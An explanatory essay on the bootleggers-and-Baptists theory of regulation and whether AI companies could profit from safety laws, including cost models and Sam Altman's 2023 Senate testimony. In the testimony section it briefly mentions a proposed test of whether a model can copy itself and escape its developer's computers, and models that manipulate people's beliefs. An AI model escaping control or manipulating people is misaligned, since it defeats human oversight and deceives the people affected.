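# Bootleggers and Baptists coalitions in AI safety legislation

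## What is the bootleggers and Baptists model?

The bootleggers and Baptists model is a theory about why legislatures pass some regulations and then keep them. The American economist Bruce Yandle proposed it in 1983. It holds that a lasting regulation tends to have support both from people who want it on moral or public-interest grounds and from people who expect to make money from it. Yandle called the moral supporters Baptists and the profiting ones bootleggers, after two groups that favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The names no longer imply religion or lawbreaking. Economists have applied the model to clean air rules, tobacco and health insurance. Since 2023 critics of the AI industry have applied it to company leaders who ask governments for safety laws, and Yandle has also written about AI in these terms.

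### Sunday closing laws

Sunday closing laws shut bars and liquor stores for one day a week. Baptist churches campaigned for them because they thought alcohol did moral harm. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, favored the laws because their legal competitors had to close on Sundays while people still wanted to drink. The idea seems to have come from talk Yandle heard as a boy in Georgia. His former colleague Richard McKenzie recalls in *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle*, edited by Boudreaux and Meiners, that people there commonly spoke of bootleggers in the woods backing the churches' campaigns.

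Each group gave the legislator something the other could not. The churches gave him a reason he could state in public, and the bootleggers gave him a share of the money they expected to earn once the law passed. The officials who had to apply the law had no complaint either, because anyone can check whether a shop is open on Sunday.

Yandle returned to the story in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) and added two points. The first is that bootleggers care much more about the details of a rule than about its principle. A Baptist might happily support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but a bootlegger never would, because it would take away his customers along with his competitors. He will fund only a ban on legal *selling*. The second is that Baptists help enforce the law after it passes. They watch, unpaid, for bars that secretly open on Sundays, which protects the bootlegger from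 competitors at no cost to him.

### The puzzle that led to the theory

Yandle had spent years as an academic collecting examples of rules that cost a great deal and achieved little. Petrochemical plants, for instance, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, even though a single target for the whole plant would have cleaned the air just as well for much less. He thought such rules were mistakes, and that the country would save billions if economists could teach regulators some supply and demand.

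In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, where he reviewed rules proposed by other agencies. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he writes that he was surprised to find that many regulators already knew quite a lot of economics, and that industries did not always oppose the costly rules they had to pay for. Some industry representatives were even afraid that he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of a few.

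Yandle stopped assuming that regulators try to minimize society's costs and supposed instead that they try to minimize their own. A uniform rule is easier to enforce and leaves an agency fewer decisions to get wrong. An agency also benefits from considering which industries employ voters in the districts of the legislators who oversee it. Firms and their workers want protection from competitors and new technology. A carefully drafted rule can give them that while the public believes that it serves only the public. Yandle thought the most successful efforts of this kind occur where a problem is real and widely felt, as it was with alcohol, and where the "solution" moves money from one group to another.

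From this he concluded that regulation is hard to undo. The groups behind a rule have already put political and other resources into winning it, and they will defend it until an outside change, such as a new technology or a jump in energy prices, makes it worthless to them. Susan Dudley, who later headed the federal office that reviews agencies' rules, observed the same resistance from the inside. She writes in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that companies generally say they want less regulation, yet coalitions of this type often form to resist the removal of a particular rule.

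### Stigler and Peltzman

Yandle was adding to earlier theories of regulation. For much of the twentieth century, most economists had treated regulation as the work of a benevolent planner correcting market failures. Stigler (1971) instead treated it as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He argued that a small group of producers, each with a lot at stake, will organise to get the rules it wants, while millions of consumers with a few dollars each at stake will not even find out what is happening. Economists now associate this argument with *regulatory capture*, the bending of a rule or a regulator to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

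Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and showed that political costs limit how much the winning group can gain. In the model, the more a rule takes from others, the harder they fight it and the more the winners must spend to quiet them, so no single interest gets everything it wants.

Moral argument plays little part in either theory. Yandle, who called his own contribution a footnote to them, argued that rhetoric matters in politics, but that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own to get a regulation passed.

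Stigler's account also has a weakness that matters for the AI case. In a chapter of *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), Peltzman conceded that it poorly explains how regulation begins. Industries fought the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era, the labour reforms of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. After losing, they took a prominent part in deciding how the new agencies would work. It is therefore less usual for an industry to ask for a new law than Stigler's theory would suggest. A company can also fill the bootlegger's role without having wanted a law, by getting involved in the drafting once some law looks unavoidable.

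### Scrubbers and owls

Yandle's favourite example is a provision of the 1977 American clean air legislation. Burning coal releases sulphur. A power plant can reduce the amount by buying low-sulphur coal, which came mostly from the western states, or by burning dirtier coal and installing a scrubber, a costly device that removes sulphur from the exhaust gas. A limit on emissions alone would have let each plant choose, but the statute required scrubbers at all new coal-fired plants, whatever coal they burned. A plant that has to pay for a scrubber anyway has much less reason to pay extra for low-sulphur coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal therefore kept a market they might have lost, and they celebrated the statute together with most environmental groups. The statute hurt western miners and electricity customers and, Yandle adds, in some cases people who simply wanted clean air.

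The goal was cleaner air, and western coal could have served it at least as well. The eastern producers' gain came entirely from the choice of one technical method over another.

His other case involves logging restrictions rather than technology. In the early 1990s, court decisions and agency rulings closed large areas of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging in order to protect the northern spotted owl. Yandle quotes a June 1992 *Wall Street Journal* story on how this benefited Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that owned forests. Weyerhaeuser had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to comply with the rules. But the restrictions had also closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to loggers, roughly fifteen times as much, and the price of lumber had soared. The company earned $86.6 million in the first quarter, 81% more than a year before.

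The owl case is weaker evidence than the scrubber case, though its numbers are more striking. They show that Weyerhaeuser profited from a conservation rule, but the company would have reported the same earnings whether or not it had lobbied for the closures. Yandle's closest evidence that it worked to get the rule is that it employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own, which is only suggestive.

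### Yandle's clues

Since bootleggers work through the details, Yandle thought that one could often detect them by reading the rule. He listed several features as clues:

- **Technology or specification standards.** The law prescribes the equipment instead of the result. This suits a firm that already uses the equipment, and suits it even better if the firm holds the patent.
- **Stricter rules for newcomers.** New and expanding plants face tighter limits than existing ones, so the established producers enjoy something like the protection of a cartel.
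- **Grandfather clauses.** Whoever was in business before a certain date is exempt.
- **Special review of new sources.** A newcomer has to get through a procedure that the incumbents never faced.

Sometimes a simple cap on output is enough to benefit the bootleggers, as with the owls. Yandle also said that bootleggers tend not to support performance standards or emissions taxes. A performance standard sets the required result but lets firms choose the method, so it rewards whichever firm finds the cheapest method, which may well be a new firm. On taxes, he asked whether anyone could think of a firm that had lobbied for more of them.

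Yandle's own 1983 article brings out a problem with these clues. Regulators like uniform, specific rules because they are easy to administer, so a legislature could adopt a technology standard without any bootlegger's involvement. Grandfather clauses have innocent explanations too, since rebuilding an old plant often costs far more than designing a new one properly. Such clues are a reason to investigate who asked for the wording, but they can't replace that investigation.

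### Paying the preacher

The early model did not specify whether or how the two groups deal with each other. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, showed that a bootlegger does best by subsidizing the Baptists' lobbying unless a certain set of conditions holds. Suppose a rule would be worth $10 million to a firm. A $100,000 gift to a campaign group then pays for itself if it raises the chance of the rule passing by more than one percentage point. The gift may also do more than the same money spent on the firm's own lobbyists if legislators listen more readily to a church than to a liquor dealer. In this example, the firm would gain nothing if its gift only replaced money that the campaigners would have raised anyway.

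He concluded that where such subsidies exist, part of the spending on private advantage will look like public-interest campaigning, and outsiders will find the two extremely hard to separate. Existing estimates of *rent-seeking* (the effort firms put into gaining income through politics) may well be too low for that reason. This result is about incentives, so it gives a reason to ask who funds a campaign, but it isn't evidence about who funds any particular one.

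In a 2014 book, Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, distinguished four ways the groups can interact. Mitch Kokai's review in Carolina Journal lists them with the book's definitions. In the *covert* mode, bootleggers act without Baptists but borrow their language. For example, an industry that wants protection from imports may talk about shielding consumers from shoddy foreign goods. By Yandle's account, American corn growers did something similar in 1998, when they used Earth Day to defend a threatened subsidy for corn-based fuel by presenting the fuel as a remedy for global warming. In the *noncooperative* mode, both groups push for the same thing without working together. In the *cooperative* mode, the bootleggers support the Baptists directly, as in Shogren's model. In the *coordinated* mode, a politician assembles the coalition.

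These categories are less distinct than they look. Sloboda (2017), in a review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, describes the noncooperative mode differently, as a split in an industry in which one part, perhaps the firms with newer technology, sides with the campaigners against the rest. The two reviews also disagree about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform of 2010. Kokai connects it with the coordinated mode because President Obama kept reshaping the bill to win over the industry. Sloboda uses it as the example of cooperation, between insurers, large retailers, unions and health-care activists, and illustrates coordination with President Clinton's effort to bring the housing industry and home-ownership activists together. Both readings are reasonable. Choosing between them depends on who did the organising, which can be hard to establish in a large coalition, even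 years afterwards.

### A test in Arkansas

Most of the literature consists of cases that authors picked because they fit the model. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl found something closer to a test, involving actual liquor sellers and Baptists.

Arkansas lets county voters decide whether local shops may sell alcohol. Since 1993, putting legalisation to a vote has required signatures from 38% of the county's registered voters. Churches in dry counties tend to oppose these petitions, as do liquor stores just across the county line, which would lose customers. Campaign committees must disclose their donors to the state, and Horpedahl's paper, *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, uses those reports to establish who paid for what. He also searched local news coverage and church newsletters for help that would not appear in financial reports.

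Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas’ Alcohol Fight*, counts 21 attempts to legalise alcohol sales across a whole county. Only ten collected enough signatures to reach the ballot, and all ten won. A petition needs signatures from 38% of registered voters, which was more than half of the votes cast in every election for which he has data, so a petition that qualifies has nearly won already. Anyone who wants to keep a county dry therefore has to stop the petition itself. In practice that means hiring lawyers to challenge signatures, which costs more than a church can usually raise from a collection.

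Sharp County, Arkansas, is the most instructive case in *Not-So-Unlikely Coalitions* (Horpedahl, 2021) because it tried to legalise alcohol sales twice. In 2008 two committees opposed the change. One raised about $18,000, nearly all of it from churches. The other raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and from distributors across the state line in Missouri. Together they spent 94.5% of their money on legal fees, took the case to the Arkansas Supreme Court and got enough signatures struck out to keep the question off the ballot. In 2012 the liquor stores did not take part. The churches raised about $11,000, spent over three-quarters of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers, and lost the vote.

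Horpedahl later counted eleven counties that legalised alcohol sales between 2006 and 2020. Liquor stores spent a large sum to prevent it in only one of them, Saline County in 2014. They spent $157,500 there, while the other side spent more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart, which wanted to sell alcohol itself.

The division of labour also looks much as Yandle described it. In Craighead County in 2014, liquor stores gave the registered opposition all of its funding, $119,900. For an interview with an opponent, a local television station went to the state director of the Arkansas Family Coalition, a religious group. The coverage did not mention the liquor stores' money.

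So Baptists without bootleggers usually lose, at least in Arkansas. The evidence that bootleggers need Baptists is thinner. Horpedahl found churches helping in almost every county where liquor stores fought a petition, which leaves next to no cases of liquor stores fighting alone. It is therefore hard to tell whether the stores would have lost without the churches or whether good lawyers would have been enough. Smith and Yandle lean towards money as the stronger partner. They compare moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to "a sailboat without a breeze," in a line that the Cato Institute quotes.

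The liquor stores also chose which petitions to oppose, so their spending may look more effective than it was. If they spent money mainly where a petition already looked weak, some of those petitions would have failed anyway. Horpedahl could not find out why the stores stayed out of the second vote in Sharp County, so this possibility is hard to rule out.

### What the model does not claim

People often use "bootleggers and Baptists" as an accusation, and as an accusation it usually goes further than the theory does.

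The theory does not require the two groups to conspire. In Sharp County, the churches and the liquor stores filed separate lawsuits, and the church group publicly objected when the courts merged them. One of its members told a newspaper that taking money from alcohol interests had always been out of the question. Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt this. Explicit alliances were rare in his data, though a pastor in Jacksonville worked openly with liquor stores after failing to raise money from churches. Boudreaux and Meiners describe anti-smoking campaigners who loathe the tobacco companies but unintentionally help produce rules that protect those companies from new competitors.

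The coalition doesn't require anyone to lie. The Baptists in Yandle's story mean what they say, and their sincerity makes the coalition work better. His bootleggers are motivated by money, but that is a simplifying assumption about their role. A real executive may believe that a rule is right and also know that it will be profitable. The model can't be used to distinguish that executive from a cynic, because both support the same bill.

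The model also implies nothing about whether the rule is good. Yandle and most of the economists who use his theory are sceptical of regulation, and Smith and Yandle argue that these coalitions waste resources on a large scale, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. For example, the Center for Growth and Opportunity cites research by Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel, who found little change in fatal road accidents in states that repealed their bans on Sunday alcohol sales. That finding is evidence against one public-safety argument for the bans, but the bootleggers' profits are not, because they would have been the same if the bans had saved lives.

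The model's greatest weakness may be that it is too easy to apply. Yandle wrote in 1999 that once one knows the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to appear everywhere. Nearly every regulation enriches somebody and has a moral argument attached, so a determined reader can find both parties behind almost any rule. Applying the theory is informative only when one can identify a firm that stood to gain, asked for this wording over another, and spent money or influence to get it.

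### Terms for the AI case

Five terms are central to arguments about AI laws. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. A *licensing regime* requires companies to have a permit, which the government can withdraw, to build or release certain AI systems. *Preemption* means that a federal law or policy overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter. Yandle noticed in the 1990s that both bootleggers and Baptists could have reasons to prefer federal rules. Firms with national markets gain from a uniform standard that keeps newcomers out, and campaigners would rather lobby Congress than fifty state legislatures.

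## What could an AI company gain from a safety law?

A safety law can require a company to pay for tests, lawyers and paperwork, and may force it to delay a product. The company can still benefit overall if the law costs its competitors more, or if the law gives it something it could not get on its own, such as protection from lawsuits. How likely that is depends heavily on the kind of law.

### Raising rivals' costs

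A firm can gain from a measure that burdens its competitors more than itself. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) gave the idea its first formal model. The paper is about antitrust law and compares the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to earn the money back later.

Raising a competitor's costs has several advantages over cutting prices to drive it out of business. A competitor with higher costs produces less, so even if it stays in business, the other firm can raise its price or sell more immediately, without taking losses first. The strategy can also be cheap. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out and cost the firm that wanted it almost nothing.

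A firm may accept higher costs for itself if its rivals' costs rise more. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage agreement that made labour more expensive for everyone but raised small firms' costs more, because large firms relied more on machinery. Regulation can have the same effect, and they note that firms sometimes use politics to get costly rules imposed on their rivals and possibly on themselves.

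### A market with two firms

A simple model gives an idea of how uneven a law's burden has to be for a firm to gain from it. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce while taking the other's output as given. Economists call this a Cournot market. The price is P = a − Q, where Q is total output and a is the price at which nobody would buy anything. Firm 1's cost per unit is c1, and firm 2's is c2.

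Firm 1's profit is its margin times its output, or (a − q1 − q2 − c1) × q1. That is largest when q1 = (a − c1 − q2)/2. Firm 2 has the same formula with the labels swapped, and solving the two equations together gives:

q1 = (a − 2c1 + c2)/3

Firm 1's margin, P − c1, works out to exactly the same expression. Its profit is therefore the square of it:

Profit of firm 1 = (a − 2c1 + c2)²/9

Suppose a rule adds t1 to firm 1's unit cost and t2 to firm 2's. The expression in brackets changes by t2 − 2·t1, so firm 1 gains only if the rule raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own (t2 > 2·t1). This is because the price rises by a third of any increase in either firm's unit cost. If one firm's cost rises by 3, the price rises by 1, so firm 1 loses 2 on every unit if the increase is its own and gains 1 if it is its rival's.

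Here are the results when a = 100 and both firms start with a unit cost of 40:

| Added cost, firm 1 | Added cost, firm 2 | Price | Profit, firm 1 | Profit, firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 10 | 64 | 484 | 196 |
| 2 | 2 | about 61.3 | about 374 | about 374 |
| 2 | 0 | about 60.7 | about 348 | about 427 |

If the costs are 2 for firm 1 and 10 for its rival, firm 1 earns 84 more than before, even after paying for compliance, at the expense of its rival and customers. Equal costs hurt both firms. Firm 1 does worst when its rival is exempt, and AI safety laws often exempt smaller companies. California's 2025 law, for example, has a category of "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

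The condition is easier to meet when there are more competitors and the rule burdens all of them. With five firms, each rival's extra cost only has to be a quarter larger than firm 1's. The condition is harder to meet when customers don't see the products as close substitutes, because fewer of them switch when one company raises its price.

Salop and Scheffman also describe an exception to the result for equal burdens. If barriers to entry protect an industry, a rule that raises every firm's costs can still raise every firm's profits. Customers must keep buying at higher prices, and the rule must make each additional unit more expensive than the average one. All the firms then produce less, and the price rises by more than their average costs.

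### Costs that do not depend on size

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law doesn't grow with sales. A company tests and documents a model once, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals’ fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost doesn't affect how much a firm wants to produce, but it may determine whether the firm stays in the market.

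Suppose the two firms above must each pay 450 to comply with a safety law. Each was earning 400, so each would now lose 50. If one of them leaves, the other produces 30 units, sells them at 70 and earns 900. After paying for compliance it has 450 left, which is 50 more than it earned before the law. A firm can therefore gain from a rule that costs more than its current profit if the rule drives out its competitor.

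But this only works if complying with the rule costs each firm between 400 and 500. If it costs less, both firms stay and are poorer, and if it costs more, even the survivor ends up with less than it had before the rule. Firm 1 also has to be confident that it can outlast firm 2, which depends on how much cash each has.

A much smaller compliance cost can keep a newcomer out. Suppose firm 1 has the market to itself and earns 900, and a start-up would have to spend 300 to develop a competing product. The start-up would earn 400 from that product, for a profit of 100. If a safety law costs each firm 150, the start-up would lose 50, so it stays out. Firm 1 pays 150 and keeps 750, whereas with a competitor it would have earned 400.

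In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain that training a leading model is very expensive while serving one more customer costs little, which already favours large producers. They warn that companies could lobby for rules that raise the barrier to entry further, such as safety standards and limits on computing power. They think such rules give established companies a relative advantage, whatever the intentions behind them.

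### Zuckerberg's remark and the European evidence

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a similar point at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing *Facebook* (2018). When Representative Fred Upton asked whether complicated regulation might protect Facebook from start-ups, Zuckerberg replied that regulation often creates rules that a larger company with "resources like ours, can easily comply with" but that a small start-up might find harder.

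Critics of AI regulation still bring this up. Nick Gillespie, writing in Reason in June 2026, quotes a similar statement by Zuckerberg and takes it as an admission that any rules Facebook was ready to help with would benefit companies of its size. But at the House hearing, Zuckerberg was agreeing with Upton's worry and gave it as a reason to be careful about regulation. His remark is good evidence that executives understand the effect, but it does little to show that Facebook wanted regulation for that reason.

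Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect the following month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of its economic effects. One study found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that firms stored 26% less data, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6% because data is a small part of those costs. According to the review, the more robust finding is that small firms bore the cost, while large firms benefited as markets became more concentrated.

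That supports the theory, but the GDPR covers small businesses as well as large ones. A law that applies only to frontier developers can't burden a small business in the same way.

### What compliance would cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules then being negotiated in Europe for general-purpose AI models. The estimate covered internal testing, an outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^24 computing operations, the total was roughly €0.8 million, or 1.34% of an investment of about €61 million. For a model trained with a hundred times as many, it was roughly €1.4 million, or 0.07% of about €2 billion.

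Relative to investment, the smaller developer's burden is about nineteen times as heavy as the larger one's, which is the pattern Zuckerberg described, but it is still small. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and so had a reason to find low costs, though it assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation, both of which raise the estimate. The share can be much larger for smaller projects. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the European law could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

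American estimates of the compliance burden are mostly in hours. When the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, it estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies, the most it expected. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that industry groups considered this far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

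Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (June 2025) estimates that complying with New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill, would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These estimates are rough because Rinehart, who opposed the bill, got them by asking several language models to read it. The draft at the time included regular outside audits, but the estimates leave out the auditors' fees.

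The compliance cost estimates are rough, but frontier developers spend so much that the error hardly matters. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends the estimated compliance cost of $815,500 about every eleven minutes. If the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would still be around 0.2% of Anthropic's annual computing bill. The Information reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) that OpenAI was on track to burn through $45 billion in cash over the year.

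Opponents of the New York bill argued that paperwork would favour large incumbents. In *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, American Innovators Network objected that start-ups could fall under the bill despite its threshold of $100 million in training costs. But a company that has spent $100 million on training can probably afford a few thousand hours of compliance work. Paperwork alone therefore does little to protect incumbents from competitors, and the cost of training protects them far more.

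These estimates exclude the cost of delay or refusal, which could be much higher. If a regulator took a month to approve a new model, Anthropic would spend more than $3 billion on computing while it waited, though not all of it on that model. A small competitor might run out of money before the regulator decided.

### Which rules would burden which rivals

An incumbent here is a company that already sells one of the leading models. Its rivals include start-ups, open-weight developers, companies some months behind, and foreign labs. The table gives the likely effects of six kinds of rule on them. These predictions are based on incentives, and the details of a particular law could reverse several of them.

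| Type of rule | Rivals it would burden most | Rivals it might miss | Would an incumbent gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | Start-ups and close followers, which need permission to build the model that would let them catch up | Foreign labs that train abroad | Probably, if it gets its own licences. It can sell its existing models while others wait. |
| Licence before release | Start-ups new to the regulator; open-weight developers, which cannot recall a published model | Foreign labs whose models people can download anyway | Often, if the regulator approves familiar applicants faster. A delay to its own next model could cancel the gain. |
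| Mandatory audits | Start-ups and close followers that are over the threshold but have little revenue | Companies below the threshold; foreign labs that don't sell in the country | Slightly |
| Published safety plans | Companies that have no such plan yet | Most others, since the cost is low | Hardly at all, apart from some public trust |
| Liability for harm | Open-weight developers, which cannot monitor how people use their models | Start-ups with few assets to lose; foreign labs beyond the reach of the courts | Usually not. It has the most money to lose in court. |
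| Limits on open weights | Open-weight developers, including foreign ones, and start-ups that build on their models | Close followers that keep their weights private | Yes, if it keeps its own weights private |

Licences offer the largest potential gain because they can stop a competitor altogether. Incumbents may benefit even if they never lobby the regulator. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models, notes that in other industries firms with many products tend to get approvals faster and with less evidence. It suggests subsidising small and new firms with applicants' fees. But if only the most powerful models need a licence, the leading company will need one first, and followers can catch up while it waits.

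Limits on open weights are the simplest case in the two-firm model. A company that never publishes its weights pays nothing to comply, so t1 is zero and any cost to the rival is a gain. The effect may extend well beyond developers who publish models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could keep companies that modify existing models from entering the market, or force them out.

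An AI company gains little from a law that requires audits and published safety plans, because its rivals can comply at little cost. California's law requires safety plans, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount even a small frontier developer could survive.

Liability tends to put incumbents at a disadvantage. A start-up may be *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor to pay what a court awards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, so they would have to pay damages. Compulsory insurance could shift some of the burden to start-ups.

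Safety pressure can even help newcomers. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models a market and assumes that large companies face closer scrutiny than small ones. The small companies can commit more safety violations without losing their reputation, so they can enter the market more easily. This resembles the row in which firm 1 pays 2 and its rival pays nothing. Competition increases, but the newcomers compete partly by being less safe.

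### Writing the standard

A company can also gain by influencing what a rule requires. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes AI firms as an emerging interest group. Policymakers don't know which rules a new technology needs and have to learn by watching people use it. Meanwhile, the industry grows and gains political power. That power depends on its money, public sympathy for it, and how many votes it can deliver and where. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be strong enough to stop them.

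The first companies in a market are also the first to get involved in politics. If a newcomer is about to overtake them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that suit their own. Newcomers can anticipate this, so copying the existing approach is safer for them than trying another. The industry may then get stuck with the approach it happened to try first. A safety law could have this effect if, for instance, it required tests that only make sense for today's kind of model. The scrubber rule worked in much the same way.

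Callander's argument is theoretical, and its closest real example is the cryptocurrency industry's large political spending in the 2024 American elections. The argument also complicates the case against AI companies that ask for laws early. If the industry's influence grows every year, it should as a whole prefer to wait. A company that wants a law now may be worried about losing its lead or about the technology itself.

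### Gains that exclude nobody

Some benefits of a safety law don't depend on harming a competitor at all.

**One national rule.** A company that operates across the United States may have to follow a different law in each state. New York requires frontier developers to report incidents within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York has since amended its law to be closer to California's, which may make compliance easier for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A single federal rule would make compliance easier still, but judging by the estimates above, the savings on paperwork would be small. A company would gain more if the federal rule were also weaker than the state laws it replaced.

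A safety law could protect an AI company from lawsuits by treating it as having been careful enough if it followed approved safety procedures, or by shielding it from certain claims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private oversight of frontier developers and argues against using tort liability, the law of compensation for harm, to make them bear the costs they impose on others. A company with billions of dollars to lose could benefit greatly from replacing an unpredictable legal risk with predictable compliance costs. It could gain this protection without making any rival worse off, although people harmed by a model might be worse off.

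**Customer trust.** A bank or a hospital can't easily check whether an AI model is safe, and it may buy less than it would if somebody trustworthy had checked. In the two-firm model, suppose an audit adds 2 to both firms' unit costs but raises a, the most any customer would pay, from 100 to 103. Each firm's profit rises from 400 to about 413, because customers' willingness to pay goes up by more than the cost. A company could pay for an audit voluntarily, but customers may trust an audit more if the company did not choose it for itself.

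A safety law could help AI companies that want to spend longer on testing but fear that competitors will release first. Vipra and Korinek note that competition can lead developers to deploy products faster and invest less in safety. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which lists OpenAI among its authors' affiliations, describes slowing down as a collective action problem that needs regulation. Suppose two companies would earn 3 each if both were careful and 2 each if both rushed, but a company that rushed alone would earn 4 and leave its careful rival with 1. Each earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 2. A rule requiring both to be careful would let them earn 3 each.

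A company could want such a rule because it fears an accident, but slowing down can also increase profits by raising prices. In the earlier example, each firm produces 20 units and earns 400. If a law limited each firm to 18 units, the price would rise from 60 to 64 and each would earn 432, even if the product were perfectly safe. Companies that privately agreed on the same limit would risk breaking competition law unless the government gave them immunity.

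## What did AI company leaders ask the Senate for in 2023?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing regime, the kind of rule that could help an incumbent most. Critics and defenders of the companies tend to leave out different parts of what he said. Other AI leaders made related requests over the following months, though not all of them wanted licences.

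### The hearing of 16 May

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies.

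In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. His surprise fits Peltzman's account of how regulation usually begins.

Altman was more definite when senators questioned him. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this and would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency. He also agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away, which Graham described as taking a company out of business (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, official transcript).

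Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman gave three:

1. **A licensing agency.** It would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and could withdraw the licence and enforce safety standards.
2. **Tests for dangerous capabilities.** A model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it. One example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
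3. **Independent audits.** Outside experts, and not only the company or the agency, would check whether a model met the standards.

Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover a technology as broad as AI. Altman replied that he wanted licences for when models approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and not for the models of the time. He said that getting there might take a long time.

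That answer weakens the simplest case against him. If existing models did not need a licence, a competitor could have caught up with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, without one. OpenAI might then have been the first company to need a licence, for its next model.

### Compute or capability

Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define the systems it covered. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though Congress would have to adjust it over time, for instance by lowering it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, but thought it would be harder to write. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and models that could help create new biological agents.

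Compute and capability thresholds would affect competitors differently. A compute threshold exempts anyone who cannot afford a very large training run, and it leaves little room for dispute about which models it covers. A capability threshold could catch a small company that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, which is presumably the reason to want one. But somebody would have to decide which capabilities count and how to test for them, and the companies with the most testing experience would have a lot of influence over that decision.

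### What critics leave out

Altman said repeatedly that the rules should not hold back start-ups, open-source projects or independent researchers. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said it could slow American companies so much that China or someone else got ahead, or impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". The second danger is the one described in the argument about raising rivals' costs, and Altman presented it as something for Congress to avoid. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead.

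In the two-firm model, a law written that way is the worst outcome for the incumbent, so it would be odd for a bootlegger to ask for one.

But Altman said that smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules, because a small model can also do great harm. More importantly, a start-up would lose the exemption once it became a serious competitor. Companies building apps on OpenAI's models were its customers, and university labs were hardly a threat. The rivals that mattered to OpenAI were those trying to train a better frontier model, and they would have needed a licence. Altman's request for exemptions is therefore evidence that he did not want to crush small companies, but much weaker evidence that he did not want protection from large ones.

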